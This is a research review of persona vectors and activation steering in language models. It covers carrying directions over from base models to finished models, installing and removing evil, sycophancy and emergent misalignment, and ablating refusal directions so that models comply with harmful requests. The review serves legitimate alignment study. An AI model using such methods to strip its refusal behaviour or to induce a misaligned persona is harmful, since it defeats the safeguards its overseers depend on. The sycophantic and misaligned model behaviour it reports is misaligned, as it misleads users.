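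The team also built evil vectors from dialogues that stop just before Alex's reply and from short stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, yet they mostly worked on each other's tests. The story vector raised evil in dialogues by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector. The one unclear result was the dialogue vector's 3.7-point gain on stories.

The vectors tended to produce different kinds of evil. In OLMo, the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism, while the vector from descriptions produced more wounded ego. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the dialogue vector produced more sadism. So a persona vector represents one version of a trait, and the source text affects which version, but a researcher couldn't use the effect in one model to predict the effect in another.

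### How well the early vectors work in the assistant

The abstract of the study reports that vectors formed this early "remain effective" in the fully post-trained model. The gains in the finished OLMo assistant give a more mixed picture:

| Trait | Earliest vector | Vector from the final base model | Assistant's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +0.1 | +11.3 | +19.4 |
| Sycophantic | +4.7 | +7.1 | +20.1 |
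| Impolite | +0.8 | +9.6 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | +0.2 | +1.2 | +8.6 |

Of the earliest vectors, only the one for sycophancy had a meaningful effect. The gain for evil was statistically significant, but at a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale it was too small to notice. Vectors for evil and impoliteness became useful only around halfway through pretraining, when they added about 5 and 6 points. Sycophancy vectors taken at 210 billion tokens worked about as well as those taken at the end of pretraining.

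No base vector had as strong an effect as the assistant's own vector. The base vector for evil had a little under 60% of the effect, and the one for humour had 13%. The comparison is only rough for impoliteness, because the team used a different layer and strength for the assistant's own vector. They also chose one strength per trait for all the base vectors, so some early vectors might work better at a different strength.

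Post-training could weaken a base vector's effect by changing the trait's direction or by making the trait harder to induce with any vector. For evil, the second seems to matter more. The base vector added 24.0 points after fine-tuning but only 12.6 after preference tuning, while the effect of the model's own vector fell from 32.3 to 17.2. The base vector was therefore about three quarters as effective as the model's own vector at both stages.

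Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, supports the main result but not the ranking of traits. Evil and impoliteness vectors already worked within its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, while the effect for sycophancy was unclear. In the finished Apertus assistant, vectors from the final base model added 29.8 points of sycophancy and 28.7 of impoliteness, both more than in OLMo, but only 4.5 of evil. The results were also noisy. A sycophancy vector from the checkpoint at 1.7 trillion tokens added 30.5 points, but one from the next checkpoint, at 2.1 trillion, added 0.2.

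Some of the loss happens before post-training begins. The earliest evil vector from Apertus had no clear effect even in the final *base* model.

Post-training evidently leaves a model's activation directions mostly unchanged. Persona vectors from one model can therefore be used directly in another with a shared training history, though their effect is weaker. This works more reliably if the two models diverged late in pretraining. The team ran no random controls on the assistants, but vectors from the earliest checkpoints served as a rough substitute because they had almost no effect at the same layer and strength. The team tested only adding traits, not removing them.

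### Truthfulness, confidence and refusal

Other experiments suggest that a direction carries over best when the model had already learned it in pretraining. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built directions for truthfulness and refusal in the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model's truthfulness direction flipped the assistant's true-or-false judgements about as well as the assistant's own direction. On six sets of statements, the two differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip.

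Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that confidence vectors from base models also change the stated confidence of the matching assistants. The Qwen2.5 7B assistant's stated confidence was normally about 88%, and the base model's vector could lower it to 39% or raise it to 99%.

A base model's refusal direction works poorly in the finished assistant. When Du's team added the assistant's own refusal direction, it refused 100% of harmless requests, but it refused only 8% when they added the base model's. Base models rarely refuse, so post-training has to build most of this behaviour. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that safety training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in three model families.

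Du's team also tested removal, by ablating the directions while the model read harmful requests. They included an intermediate version of Llama that had been through fine-tuning only:

| Direction from → used in | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests refused after ablating it |
|---|---|---|
| Base → fine-tuned | 85% (normally 1%) | 99% (normally 99%) |
| Fine-tuned → finished | 98% (normally 0%) | 36% (normally 98%) |
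| Finished → finished | 100% (normally 0%) | 1% (normally 98%) |

Here a copied direction installs a behaviour better than it removes one, the reverse of the usual expectation. This can happen when the copy is only partly aligned with the correct direction. If the cosine between them is c, ablating the copy from an activation that lies along the correct direction leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the activation's component in that direction. With c = 0.5, three quarters of the behaviour's signal remains, and ablation has no strength setting to increase. Adding the copy moves the activation only half as far along the correct direction as intended, but the researcher can double the strength and accept more disturbance. Part of the failure in the first row has another cause, because ablating even the fine-tuned model's own direction only lowered its refusals to 79%.

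### Vectors that make a base model answer as an assistant

If an assistant's character consists largely of directions from pretraining, then adding the right vectors to a base model should produce an assistant. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, tries this with Qwen3-4B-Base. It keeps the model frozen and adds one vector at each of the 36 layers, or three per layer in some runs. The vectors contain 92,000 to 276,000 numbers in total, compared with about 4 billion in the model.

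The author trained the vectors by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a model's weights, instead of computing them as differences of means. Training used between 100 and 20,000 example conversations, and each step changed the vectors slightly so that the model predicted those conversations better.

With the best vectors, the base model followed instructions, called itself an AI assistant and came close to the official Qwen3-4B assistant on a simple test of 25 tasks. Its main weakness was that it often failed to end its message and went on to write the user's next one, especially in long or repetitive conversations. With one of the better sets of vectors, this typically happened after six to eight exchanges. The test was informal, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the only judge, and the author's own impression of which vectors were best did not match the scores. Two of the eleven runs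 produced gibberish.

Training chooses a vector because it lowers the prediction error, and the model may never have used that direction before. Like a persona vector, a trained vector is not unique. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained eight sets of vectors in sequence on a science task, requiring each set to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%. The Qwen result therefore can't identify a unique assistant direction in a base model.

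It is better evidence that the base model already had the relevant abilities, because fixed vectors seem poor at teaching new ones. Cai's team found that one trained vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gains from reinforcement learning on most tasks. The vectors were much worse at imitating a model that differed more from the original. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar limit in image generators, where steering vectors fell short when fine-tuning taught the model to draw a subject it couldn't draw before.

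Base models also show some of the assistant's manner without steering. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight pairs of base and assistant models about themselves. The base models gave disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in 12% of answers, and the assistants did so in 53% when used in their normal chat format. The assistant's helpfulness may come from human examples, since *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that steering base models towards the assistant mostly produced helpful human characters.

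A "base" model may already have had some assistant training, though. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen2.5 mixed instruction data into its pretraining, while those of Google's Gemma 2 kept the two separate. Xu built a direction for explaining things by analogy in both families. The directions from the base and assistant versions had peak cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.97 in Qwen2.5 but only 0.37 to 0.66 in Gemma 2, and steering hardly worked in the Gemma base models. That failure is hard to interpret, because Xu's score also rewarded following instructions, which those models can't do. But if Qwen3's pretraining resembled Qwen2.5's, the LessWrong vectors may have brought out behaviour that Qwen3-4B-Base had learned from assistant data. Repeating the LessWrong experiment on a Gemma 2 base model would be a fairer test.

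Even a success there would provide little evidence about values, because the 25 tasks measured helpfulness, coherence, following instructions and ending messages properly. They did not test whether the steered model would stay honest under pressure or refuse a harmful request, and Du's results suggest that refusal, at least, depends heavily on post-training.

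## Bad medical advice: removing a trained trait compared with installing it

When fine-tuning trains only an adapter, the original and fine-tuned models share every original weight, and a direction from one can be used in the other without adjustment. In 2026 a single researcher used such a pair to compare removing a trait with installing it. The original model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the bad-advice model was the same Qwen with a rank-1 adapter that another team had trained on harmful answers to medical questions. Removing the difference between the two models from the bad-advice model partly corrected its behavior, but adding that difference to the original model had little effect. Other studies have installed misalignment with a single direction, so the weak effect here needs explaining.

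### The same direction, removed and added

The researcher ran the same medical prompts through the bad-advice model and its clean parent, averaged each model's activations at each layer, and subtracted the parent's average from the bad-advice model's. To remove the trait, the researcher deleted the resulting direction from the bad-advice model. To install it, the researcher added the direction to the clean parent at layer 15 of 28, scaled to half the length of a typical activation there. Each version then answered 15 new medical questions, and a language model graded the answers without being told which version had written them.

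| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean parent | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean parent, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Clean parent, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad-advice model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Bad-advice model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the trait and installing it each changed the number of safe answers by five. A random direction of the same length reduced the clean parent's safe answers by two, so part of the loss from installing the trait came from general disturbance. The real direction produced only one more unsafe answer than the random one, while removal eliminated seven of the twelve unsafe answers.

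With 15 questions, this is weak evidence that the direction can't install anything. If the direction were no better than a random one, a gap of three or more safe answers between them would still appear about four times in ten. The test could also have missed a larger effect. The evidence for removal is firmer because the researcher repeated that test on 36 questions. Safe answers rose from 3 to 10 and unsafe ones fell from 29 to 18, so half the answers were still unsafe.

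The removal test also lacks a random control for the written answers. The researcher deleted random directions but reported the effect only on multiple-choice scores, where it was close to zero. The effect on written answers would probably also have been small, because activations have only a small component along a random direction.

### Why the multiple-choice score suggested success

The installation had worked according to the multiple-choice score. For each medical question, the researcher took the logit of the safe option, which is the raw score the model gives it as the next token, and subtracted the logit of the unsafe option. Each point of this margin multiplies the odds of the safe option by about 2.7. The clean parent's margin was +25.1, so it would almost never choose the unsafe option. Adding the direction lowered the margin to −0.2, while adding the random direction lowered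 it only to +19.9.

However, a margin of −0.2 on a single question means choosing the unsafe option about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The steered model had lost its preference between the two options, but we can't tell from the score whether a model has done that or learned to prefer the harmful one.

A multiple-choice question also supplies the bad advice, so the model only has to pick a letter. In a written answer, the model has to produce the bad advice itself and sustain it for many tokens, and it can return to its ordinary behavior at any token. Gao and colleagues found the same gap with a published refusal direction.

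The choice of strength made the disagreement more likely. The researcher used the strength at which the real and random directions differed most on the multiple-choice score, and did not search for the strength that produced the most unsafe writing. At higher strengths the random direction also destroyed the margin, so those results are weak evidence about the real one.

The score was misleading for other methods too. A system prompt asking the bad-advice model to be safe had a slightly higher margin than three safe example answers placed in the prompt (12.7 against 11.7). But when the model wrote answers, only 10 out of 36 were safe with the system prompt, compared with 23 with the examples.

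### Pasting in 17 attention heads

In the most effective repair, the researcher ran both models on the same question and replaced the outputs of a few attention heads in the bad-advice model with the clean parent's. This repair did not use an activation direction.

To find those heads, the researcher searched through Qwen2.5-7B's 784 attention heads and its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and were divided into 224 pieces. The researcher took the 200 parts that the adapter had changed most, pasted in each one alone, and kept those that clearly moved the multiple-choice margin towards safety. The researcher then added them to a combined set one at a time, rejecting any that changed the scores on an unrelated science test too much. The final set contained 17 heads, all between layers 12 and 19, and no feed-forward pieces.

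| Repair of the bad-advice model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| System prompt asking for safety | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| 17 heads pasted in | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| *Clean parent, for comparison* | 30 | 5 | 1 |

The repaired model based a child's dose on weight instead of giving a flat 500 mg, and it treated chest tightness after one flight of stairs as a possible heart problem. Its accuracy on the science test stayed at 100%.

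The pasted heads carry much more information than a direction does. Each head in this model outputs 128 numbers, so the paste replaces 2,176 numbers at every token. The clean parent computes these numbers for each question, whereas a direction is the same for every question. The other model's answer therefore comes partly from the clean parent, and the paste requires running both models. It is better evidence of where the two models differ than of how compactly the difference could be stored.

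Some of the effect may also not be specific to medicine. Pasting in the 17 heads raised the medical margin by 8.0 points, compared with 1.5 for 17 random parts. But it also raised the margin on the science questions by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the random parts, and a purely medical repair should not have changed that margin.

The researcher repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an adapter trained on the same kind of data. The first attempt used the limit on changes to the science score from Qwen, which was too strict for Llama, and found only five parts that barely changed the model. After trying 13 settings, the researcher found 14 parts that raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for Llama's clean parent. On the same 30 questions, the repaired Qwen gave 25 safe answers and its clean parent gave 22. A repair can't really be better than the model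 it copies from, so a difference of three answers is probably noise.

The researcher never tried the reverse paste, from the bad-advice model into the clean parent, so the best removal method was not tested for installation. The contrast between the successful paste and the failed added direction therefore compares two different operations. All of the results come from one researcher, one random seed and one kind of training data, with a language model rather than clinicians as the judge.

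An informal test on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a much smaller model, had a similar outcome. It used a direction pointing from an honest mechanic to a car salesman who presents flaws as features. Subtracting the direction made several exaggerated characters report facts plainly. Adding it outside the car domain produced theatrical sales talk and then nonsense, rather than skilful spin. The test adds little evidence because the direction came from only five examples and the author judged the outputs by eye.

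### Directions that did install misalignment

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports both installing and removing misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team computed a direction by subtracting a misaligned model's activations on its aligned answers from those on its misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

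Steering with the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o can also either install or remove misalignment, but Wang and colleagues found the feature by a very different method. Of the 2.1 million features in their sparse autoencoder, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it produces answers that sound like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

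OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that removal with this feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Steering strongly enough to install misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the failed installation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, because they used the same Qwen and Llama models. They tested 25 to 39 features per model, chosen because fine-tuning on bad advice had changed their activity and their descriptions seemed relevant. They asked each steered model eight general questions, 30 times each, and allowed at most 10% incoherent answers.

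| Model | Features that installed misalignment | Misaligned answers with the best feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62% |

Fine-tuning on bad advice gave rates of 17 to 35% across the four models, so in Gemma 3 a single direction produced a higher rate than fine-tuning did. Random features from the same pool almost never had an effect. In Qwen, their best coherent rate averaged 0.2%.

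### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in how they built the direction, which model they steered, how hard they pushed and what they measured.

| Study | Direction | Model | Strength | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-advice test | Bad-advice model minus clean parent, on medical prompts | Qwen2.5 7B | Half a typical activation | Safety of medical advice |
| Wang and colleagues | Best of 1,000 features | GPT-4o | Highest with at most 10% incoherent answers | Malicious or unethical answers to 44 prompts |
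| Vetter and colleagues | Best of 25 to 39 features | 7 to 27 billion parameters | Most effective with at most 10% incoherent answers | Misaligned answers to 8 general questions |

Building the direction from prompts instead of misaligned answers may have weakened it, because a model reading a medical question may not yet represent much of the harmful answer it is about to give. But this construction doesn't rule out installing the trait. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on identical prompts, and adding the result caused broad misalignment.

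Size can't be the whole explanation either, since Vetter and colleagues installed misalignment in the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen. They also steered it at the same layer, 15. Their largest model was the easiest to misalign and their smallest the hardest, but four models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the models' other differences.

Steering strength generally matters a great deal. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Qwen3.5-27B was most misaligned at a moderate strength. At strength 1 it stayed coherent and showed little misalignment, and at strength 5 only 4 of its 313 answers were coherent enough to count. A strength chosen by multiple-choice score could easily fall outside this narrow range. Still, the strength in the medical test was not unusually low. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*,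 from December 2025, steered GPT-4o at 0.4 times the typical activation length, and its misaligned-persona features worked at that strength.

Selection is a better explanation, because the successful studies of features tried many directions and reported the best, while the medical test tried only one. In Qwen, four in five of the 25 features that Vetter and colleagues had picked as promising failed to install misalignment, and the average rate of misalignment across all 25 was only 3.3%. A researcher who tried one of them at random would probably have concluded that installation doesn't work.

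The measures differ even more. The medical test asked whether the model gave harmful advice on medical questions much like those in the training data, while the other studies asked general questions and looked for malice. Wang and colleagues showed that different features control these two behaviours. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods, whereas a satire feature did increase falsehoods. Bad medical advice consists largely of plausible falsehoods, so even the toxic persona feature might not have produced harmful advice on the medical test. The medical direction might have made Qwen malicious on general questions, but the installation test did not include any.

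Selection and measurement together could explain the whole conflict. An easy way to check this would be to swap the tests, asking the 15 medical questions after adding the best Qwen feature and the eight general questions after adding the medical direction.

### Subject matter in the direction

A difference between a fine-tuned model and its parent reflects everything the training changed, including any shift toward the topic of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of the difference can come from the topic. It compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals, including versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice.

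They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, rather than prompts about the training topic, and averaged the difference between the models' activations on the first five tokens of each sample. They then scaled up this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the Qwen model trained on financial advice wrote "Triple the risk to make returns? High-growth stocks help you earn big."

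An AI agent that saw these differences and steered texts, and could ask the models five questions, identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models, with 50 questions, identified it for 39%.

Minder and colleagues favour a kind of overfitting as the explanation. If every training example is about medicine, a model can predict the examples better with a constant bias towards medicine. They tested this on models trained to believe false facts, by setting each fine-tuned model's activations along the difference between it and the original model back to the original's values. This worsened predictions of the training text but improved predictions of unrelated text in two of three models, as one would expect if a constant bias towards the training topic hurts predictions on other topics.

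Adding an activation difference may therefore transfer subject matter more than disposition. This could explain why the installation failed, because a push towards medicine changes little when the question is already medical. The explanation is uncertain because the two experiments differed. The researcher built the medical direction from medical prompts instead of web text, and Minder and colleagues steered the fine-tuned models, which already had the disposition, instead of their clean parents.

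Other ways of building a direction can reduce the problem. Vetter and colleagues selected their features by comparing a model trained on bad advice with one trained on *good* advice from the same field, so a shift towards medicine or law largely cancels out. Soligo and colleagues compared misaligned and aligned answers from one model, which removes the effect of medical training but introduces differences between the answers themselves. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a direction from 50 such pairs and uses it only for tracing, since it may also reflect the content or style of the answers.

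Changing the training data also weakens the traces. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents made the traces in the false-fact models much weaker. With two unrelated documents for every training document, steering had almost no effect beyond normal. However, the extra data sometimes made the model learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. Directions taken from narrow fine-tunes may therefore be a poor guide to directions for a broadly trained character.

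### Whether removal restores something intact

The researcher attributes the asymmetry to the adapter overriding Qwen's safe behaviour without erasing it. On this account, removal only requires weakening the adapter enough for the safe behaviour to return. Installation has no existing behaviour to restore, and if the bad behaviour is spread over many small changes, no single direction contains it.

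If the adapter produces bad advice by outweighing the model's safe behaviour, adding a direction should shift the balance as much as removing it does. Removal can then succeed where addition fails only if the adapter's effect is spread over several directions and barely exceeds the safe behaviour. For example, suppose safe behaviour has a strength of 5 and the adapter opposes it with three directions of strength 2 each. Bad advice wins by 6 to 5. Removing one direction leaves 4 against 5, so the safe answer returns. Adding that direction to the clean parent gives 2 against 5, so the model still answers safely. Tripling the direction's strength would be enough in this example, but a real model may become incoherent first. Experiments with a multi-dimensional subspace have tried adding several directions together.

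Three findings fit this picture. The parts that the adapter changed most were not the parts that moved the behaviour (rank correlation −0.17). A crosscoder, a tool for finding features shared by two models or unique to one, found none unique to the bad-advice model. However, its closest candidate responded to chat formatting, so it may have missed the behaviour. On non-medical questions, the two models had the same most likely next token 83% of the time, but differing on one token in six is a lot for an adapter that is supposed to have changed little outside medicine.

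OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o provide stronger support. Fine-tuning on bad advice made some features less active, and many of these related to answering questions and giving sensible advice. Turning them back up re-aligned the misaligned models. Turning up the most effective one, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona feature, brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But turning down many of the same features in the original GPT-4o caused little misalignment.

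Vetter and colleagues found the same kind of repair in small models. After Qwen's medical training, turning up a feature for safety and consent warnings cut its rate of misaligned answers from 20.7% to 2.5%. The features best at installing misalignment were not always good at removing it. In Qwen, the feature that best installed misalignment did not consistently re-align the model across the three training topics.

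These results suggest that the difference between the two models in the medical test probably combines more of a bad persona, less of the assistant persona and a push towards medicine. If so, deleting that difference repairs the model effectively because it lets the assistant persona recover. Adding it to the clean parent mostly weakens the assistant persona, which does little by itself, and only the bad-persona part can install anything. Nobody has split the medical direction into these parts to check.

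Retraining experiments also fit restoration. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then re-aligned it with harmless examples, which did not have to involve code. After retraining on correct health advice, only 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. However, it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice had restored its general good behaviour without removing everything it had learned from the harmful training.

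The claim that frozen weights matter is less convincing. For an input x, an adapter adds BAx to the original output Wx, where B and A are its two thin matrices. Since Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x, merging the adapter into the weights doesn't change the model's behaviour. Full fine-tuning also produces the old weights plus a change. If the safe behaviour survives under an adapter, the reason must be that the change is small or simple, and a small full fine-tune might preserve it just as well. The researcher had no fully fine-tuned model to test this on.

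Removing a trait that has no clean parent seems to be harder. The same researcher tried to remove sycophancy that a chat model had acquired in its ordinary training. Switching off 12 parts, chosen by a similar search, lowered sycophantic choices only from 97% to 78%. But this method is also weaker than pasting, because it doesn't put healthy values in place of the ones it removes.

When the researcher switched off the parts of the model supporting sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together, psychopathic choices rose from 9% to 35% and narcissistic ones from 20% to 36%. This could mean that the assistant's character suppresses worse ones, as OpenAI suggests. But each question had two options, so a model answering at random would score 50%, and the scores for all these traits moved towards 50%. Accuracy on the control questions also fell by 7 points, so general damage may explain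 part of the change.

Removing a trait is not always easier than installing it. Ablation was the less reliable operation in the Big Five results, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on artificial tasks. A single direction easily made an aligned model misaligned but only partly reversed misalignment that came from training. The proposed explanation is that training had moved the model to a new state that fitted its data better, and one direction couldn't fully undo that change. A lightly trained adapter may leave the old behaviour recoverable, while longer or broader training may replace it. If so, the amount and variety of training would matter more for a trained character than whether the character corresponds to a direction.

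## A misalignment subspace that can be injected and blocked but not edited out

The medical-advice direction came from a model that had already learned to misbehave, so it probably mixed the bad character with the subject matter of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf avoided this by building directions from the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. Adding one of these directions at each of three layers made the model broadly misaligned, and removing them throughout a harmful fine-tune prevented misalignment. Three attempts to delete such directions from the weights had almost no effect.

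### The same text from two speakers

Most persona vectors compare activations from different answers, so they may include differences in what the answers say. Nadaf kept the text fixed. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt, then processes that same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a careful and helpful writer. The vector for the speaker is the average activation under the harmful prompt minus the average under the careful one.

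The answer tokens are the same in both passes, so the vector can only come from the prompts. It may still reflect accidental differences between the prompts, such as length. A model can also represent who is speaking without acting like that speaker, so only an intervention can show whether the vector affects behaviour.

Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) at 24 middle layers, which gave 288 vectors per domain. Because the vectors don't all point the same way, Nadaf summarized them with the four perpendicular directions that together account for as much of them as possible (the top singular vectors). All the combinations of these four directions form a rank-4 subspace, much as two perpendicular directions define a plane.

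To compare two such subspaces, let U and V be matrices whose four columns are the directions of each:

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

Here UᵀV contains the dot product of each basis direction in one subspace with each basis direction in the other, and ‖·‖² adds up their squares. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, a floor and a wall share the direction of the line where they meet and are otherwise perpendicular, so the squares add up to 1. Dividing by 2, the dimension of a plane, gives an overlap of 1/2.

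Two random rank-4 subspaces of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The subspaces for the four domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times as much, and the six pairs ranged from 0.479 to 0.545. Describing the speaker as reckless therefore changes the activations in similar ways whether the text is about medicine or code.

The figure of 657 is less impressive than it sounds, because random subspaces are a very weak baseline. Nadaf repeated the procedure with prompts that changed the writing style or the topic, and the resulting subspaces also recurred across domains.

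| Contrast between the prompts | Overlap across domains | Overlap of its shared core with the persona core |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless or careful speaker | 0.513 | – |
| Writing style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |

### How much of the persona is style

A persona direction might mostly capture tone of voice, if a reckless writer sounds more casual than a careful one. To check, Nadaf combined the four domains' subspaces into a shared core of eight directions for each contrast, persona and style. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182, so about 82% of it lies outside the style core, which is good evidence that the persona is more than a writing style.

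The two cores still overlap over a hundred times more than random cores would (about 0.0016), and most of that overlap comes from one or two of the eight directions. For comparison with the 82%, the persona subspaces of two different domains lie about half outside each other. By this measure, the persona shares a little over a third as much with style as it shares with itself across domains. The style core came from 12 contrasts, such as formal against casual and terse against florid, and other contrasts might have overlapped more.

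A transplanted persona direction will therefore probably bring some of the character's writing style with it. But persona and style seem separate enough that a researcher could try deleting the style component before the transplant.

### Adding the direction to a clean model

For the interventions, Nadaf built a rank-4 subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model's 48, and saved all three before training any model on harmful data. In the injection test, Nadaf added only the leading direction at each layer, at every token of the untouched model's answers, and measured its strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

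At each strength, a judge model scored 700 answers spread over 83 questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Strength | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Misaligned with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
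| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 5% | 1.6% |

The rate falls at strength 0.50 only because hardly any answers are coherent. Of those that are, 87% are misaligned.

Nadaf's direction installed misalignment much more clearly than the medical direction did. Nadaf fixed the direction in advance, whereas the successful studies of features had picked the best of many candidates, so installing misalignment does not require that kind of search. The use of general questions may explain more of the difference. Nadaf also tried ten strengths and steered at three layers, while the written medical test used one strength at one layer.

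At strength 0.30, the injected model's rate was 45.4%, compared with 27.7% for a model that Nadaf had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. However, the injected model's average alignment score was slightly better, at 38.8 compared with 34.0. The judge gave most of the fine-tuned model's answers a score of either 20 or 30, and only the 20s count as misaligned, so small changes in scoring can change the rate a lot. The rate also depends on how answers are counted. Giving every answer equal weight and including answers on the training topic raises the injected model's rate to 58.3%. It is safer to conclude that injection made the model roughly as misaligned as fine-tuning did.

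### Blocking the subspace during fine-tuning

Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on the financial advice while deleting the whole subspace at the three layers. If Q is the matrix whose columns are the four directions at a layer, the operation is:

h → h − QQᵀh

This is ablation with four directions instead of one, and it also stops the training signal from passing back through them. Nadaf turned the ablation off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without the subspace.

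One further experiment deleted the subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations, and another deleted it from the activations of an already misaligned model while it answered.

| Where and when the subspace was absent | Misaligned answers | Without the deletion | With a random subspace deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Weight updates, throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% | Not tested |
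| Activations, after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |

Deleting the subspace from the activations during training kept misalignment at or very near zero through a second pass over the data, and at zero when the data was about extreme sports. The subspace overlaps the direction for the ordinary assistant character (cosine 0.565), but removing the overlap beforehand made no difference.

The narrow behaviour disappeared as well. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave bad advice in 90% of its answers on its training topic, and the protected model never did. Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points for this drop. A model that had learned nothing from the harmful data would produce the same results, so the experiment doesn't show that training can preserve a narrow behaviour while stopping it from spreading.

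It is also unclear whether the deletion removed a specifically malicious persona or the model's ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf's test of how readily a model writes a villain's lines on request could help distinguish the two, but Nadaf did not run it on this model. Drake and Eberstadt tried a similar deletion with insecure code in another size of Qwen2.5. Misalignment fell, though not to zero, and the model kept the narrow coding skill.

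The random control also has a weakness, because a random subspace contains very little of the model's activity, much less than the persona subspace. Deleting any heavily used subspace might have had some effect, and Nadaf did not test another one as a control.

Deleting the subspace from the weight updates probably failed for the same reason as Grant and colleagues' attempt to delete evil from the training signal. Training can still produce the trait indirectly, through other directions. Deleting the persona direction from the activations blocks this route as well. When Nadaf did the reverse and allowed only updates along the persona subspace, 11.5% of answers were misaligned. Training can therefore produce misalignment through those directions but doesn't need them.

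Deleting the subspace after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment. Interventions on other directions have removed much more. Nadaf notes that Soligo and colleagues cut one model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25% by ablating their direction at every layer, and to 4% by ablating it at one layer. Vetter and colleagues brought Gemma 2's rate close to 1% by steering against a single feature. Both teams found their directions using misaligned models. Fine-tuning may add parts of the trait that a description of a reckless speaker does not evoke, and a direction built before fine-tuning would miss those parts.

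Nadaf ran all the interventions on one 14-billion-parameter model. Adapters trained on medical, financial and sports advice shifted its activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But Nadaf cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

### Three edits to the weights

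An edit to the weights would make removal permanent. Each layer has two matrices that add their output to the residual stream, and all three of Nadaf's edits change such matrices in the same way:

W → W − UUᵀW

This deletes whatever part of the matrix's output lies in the subspace U.

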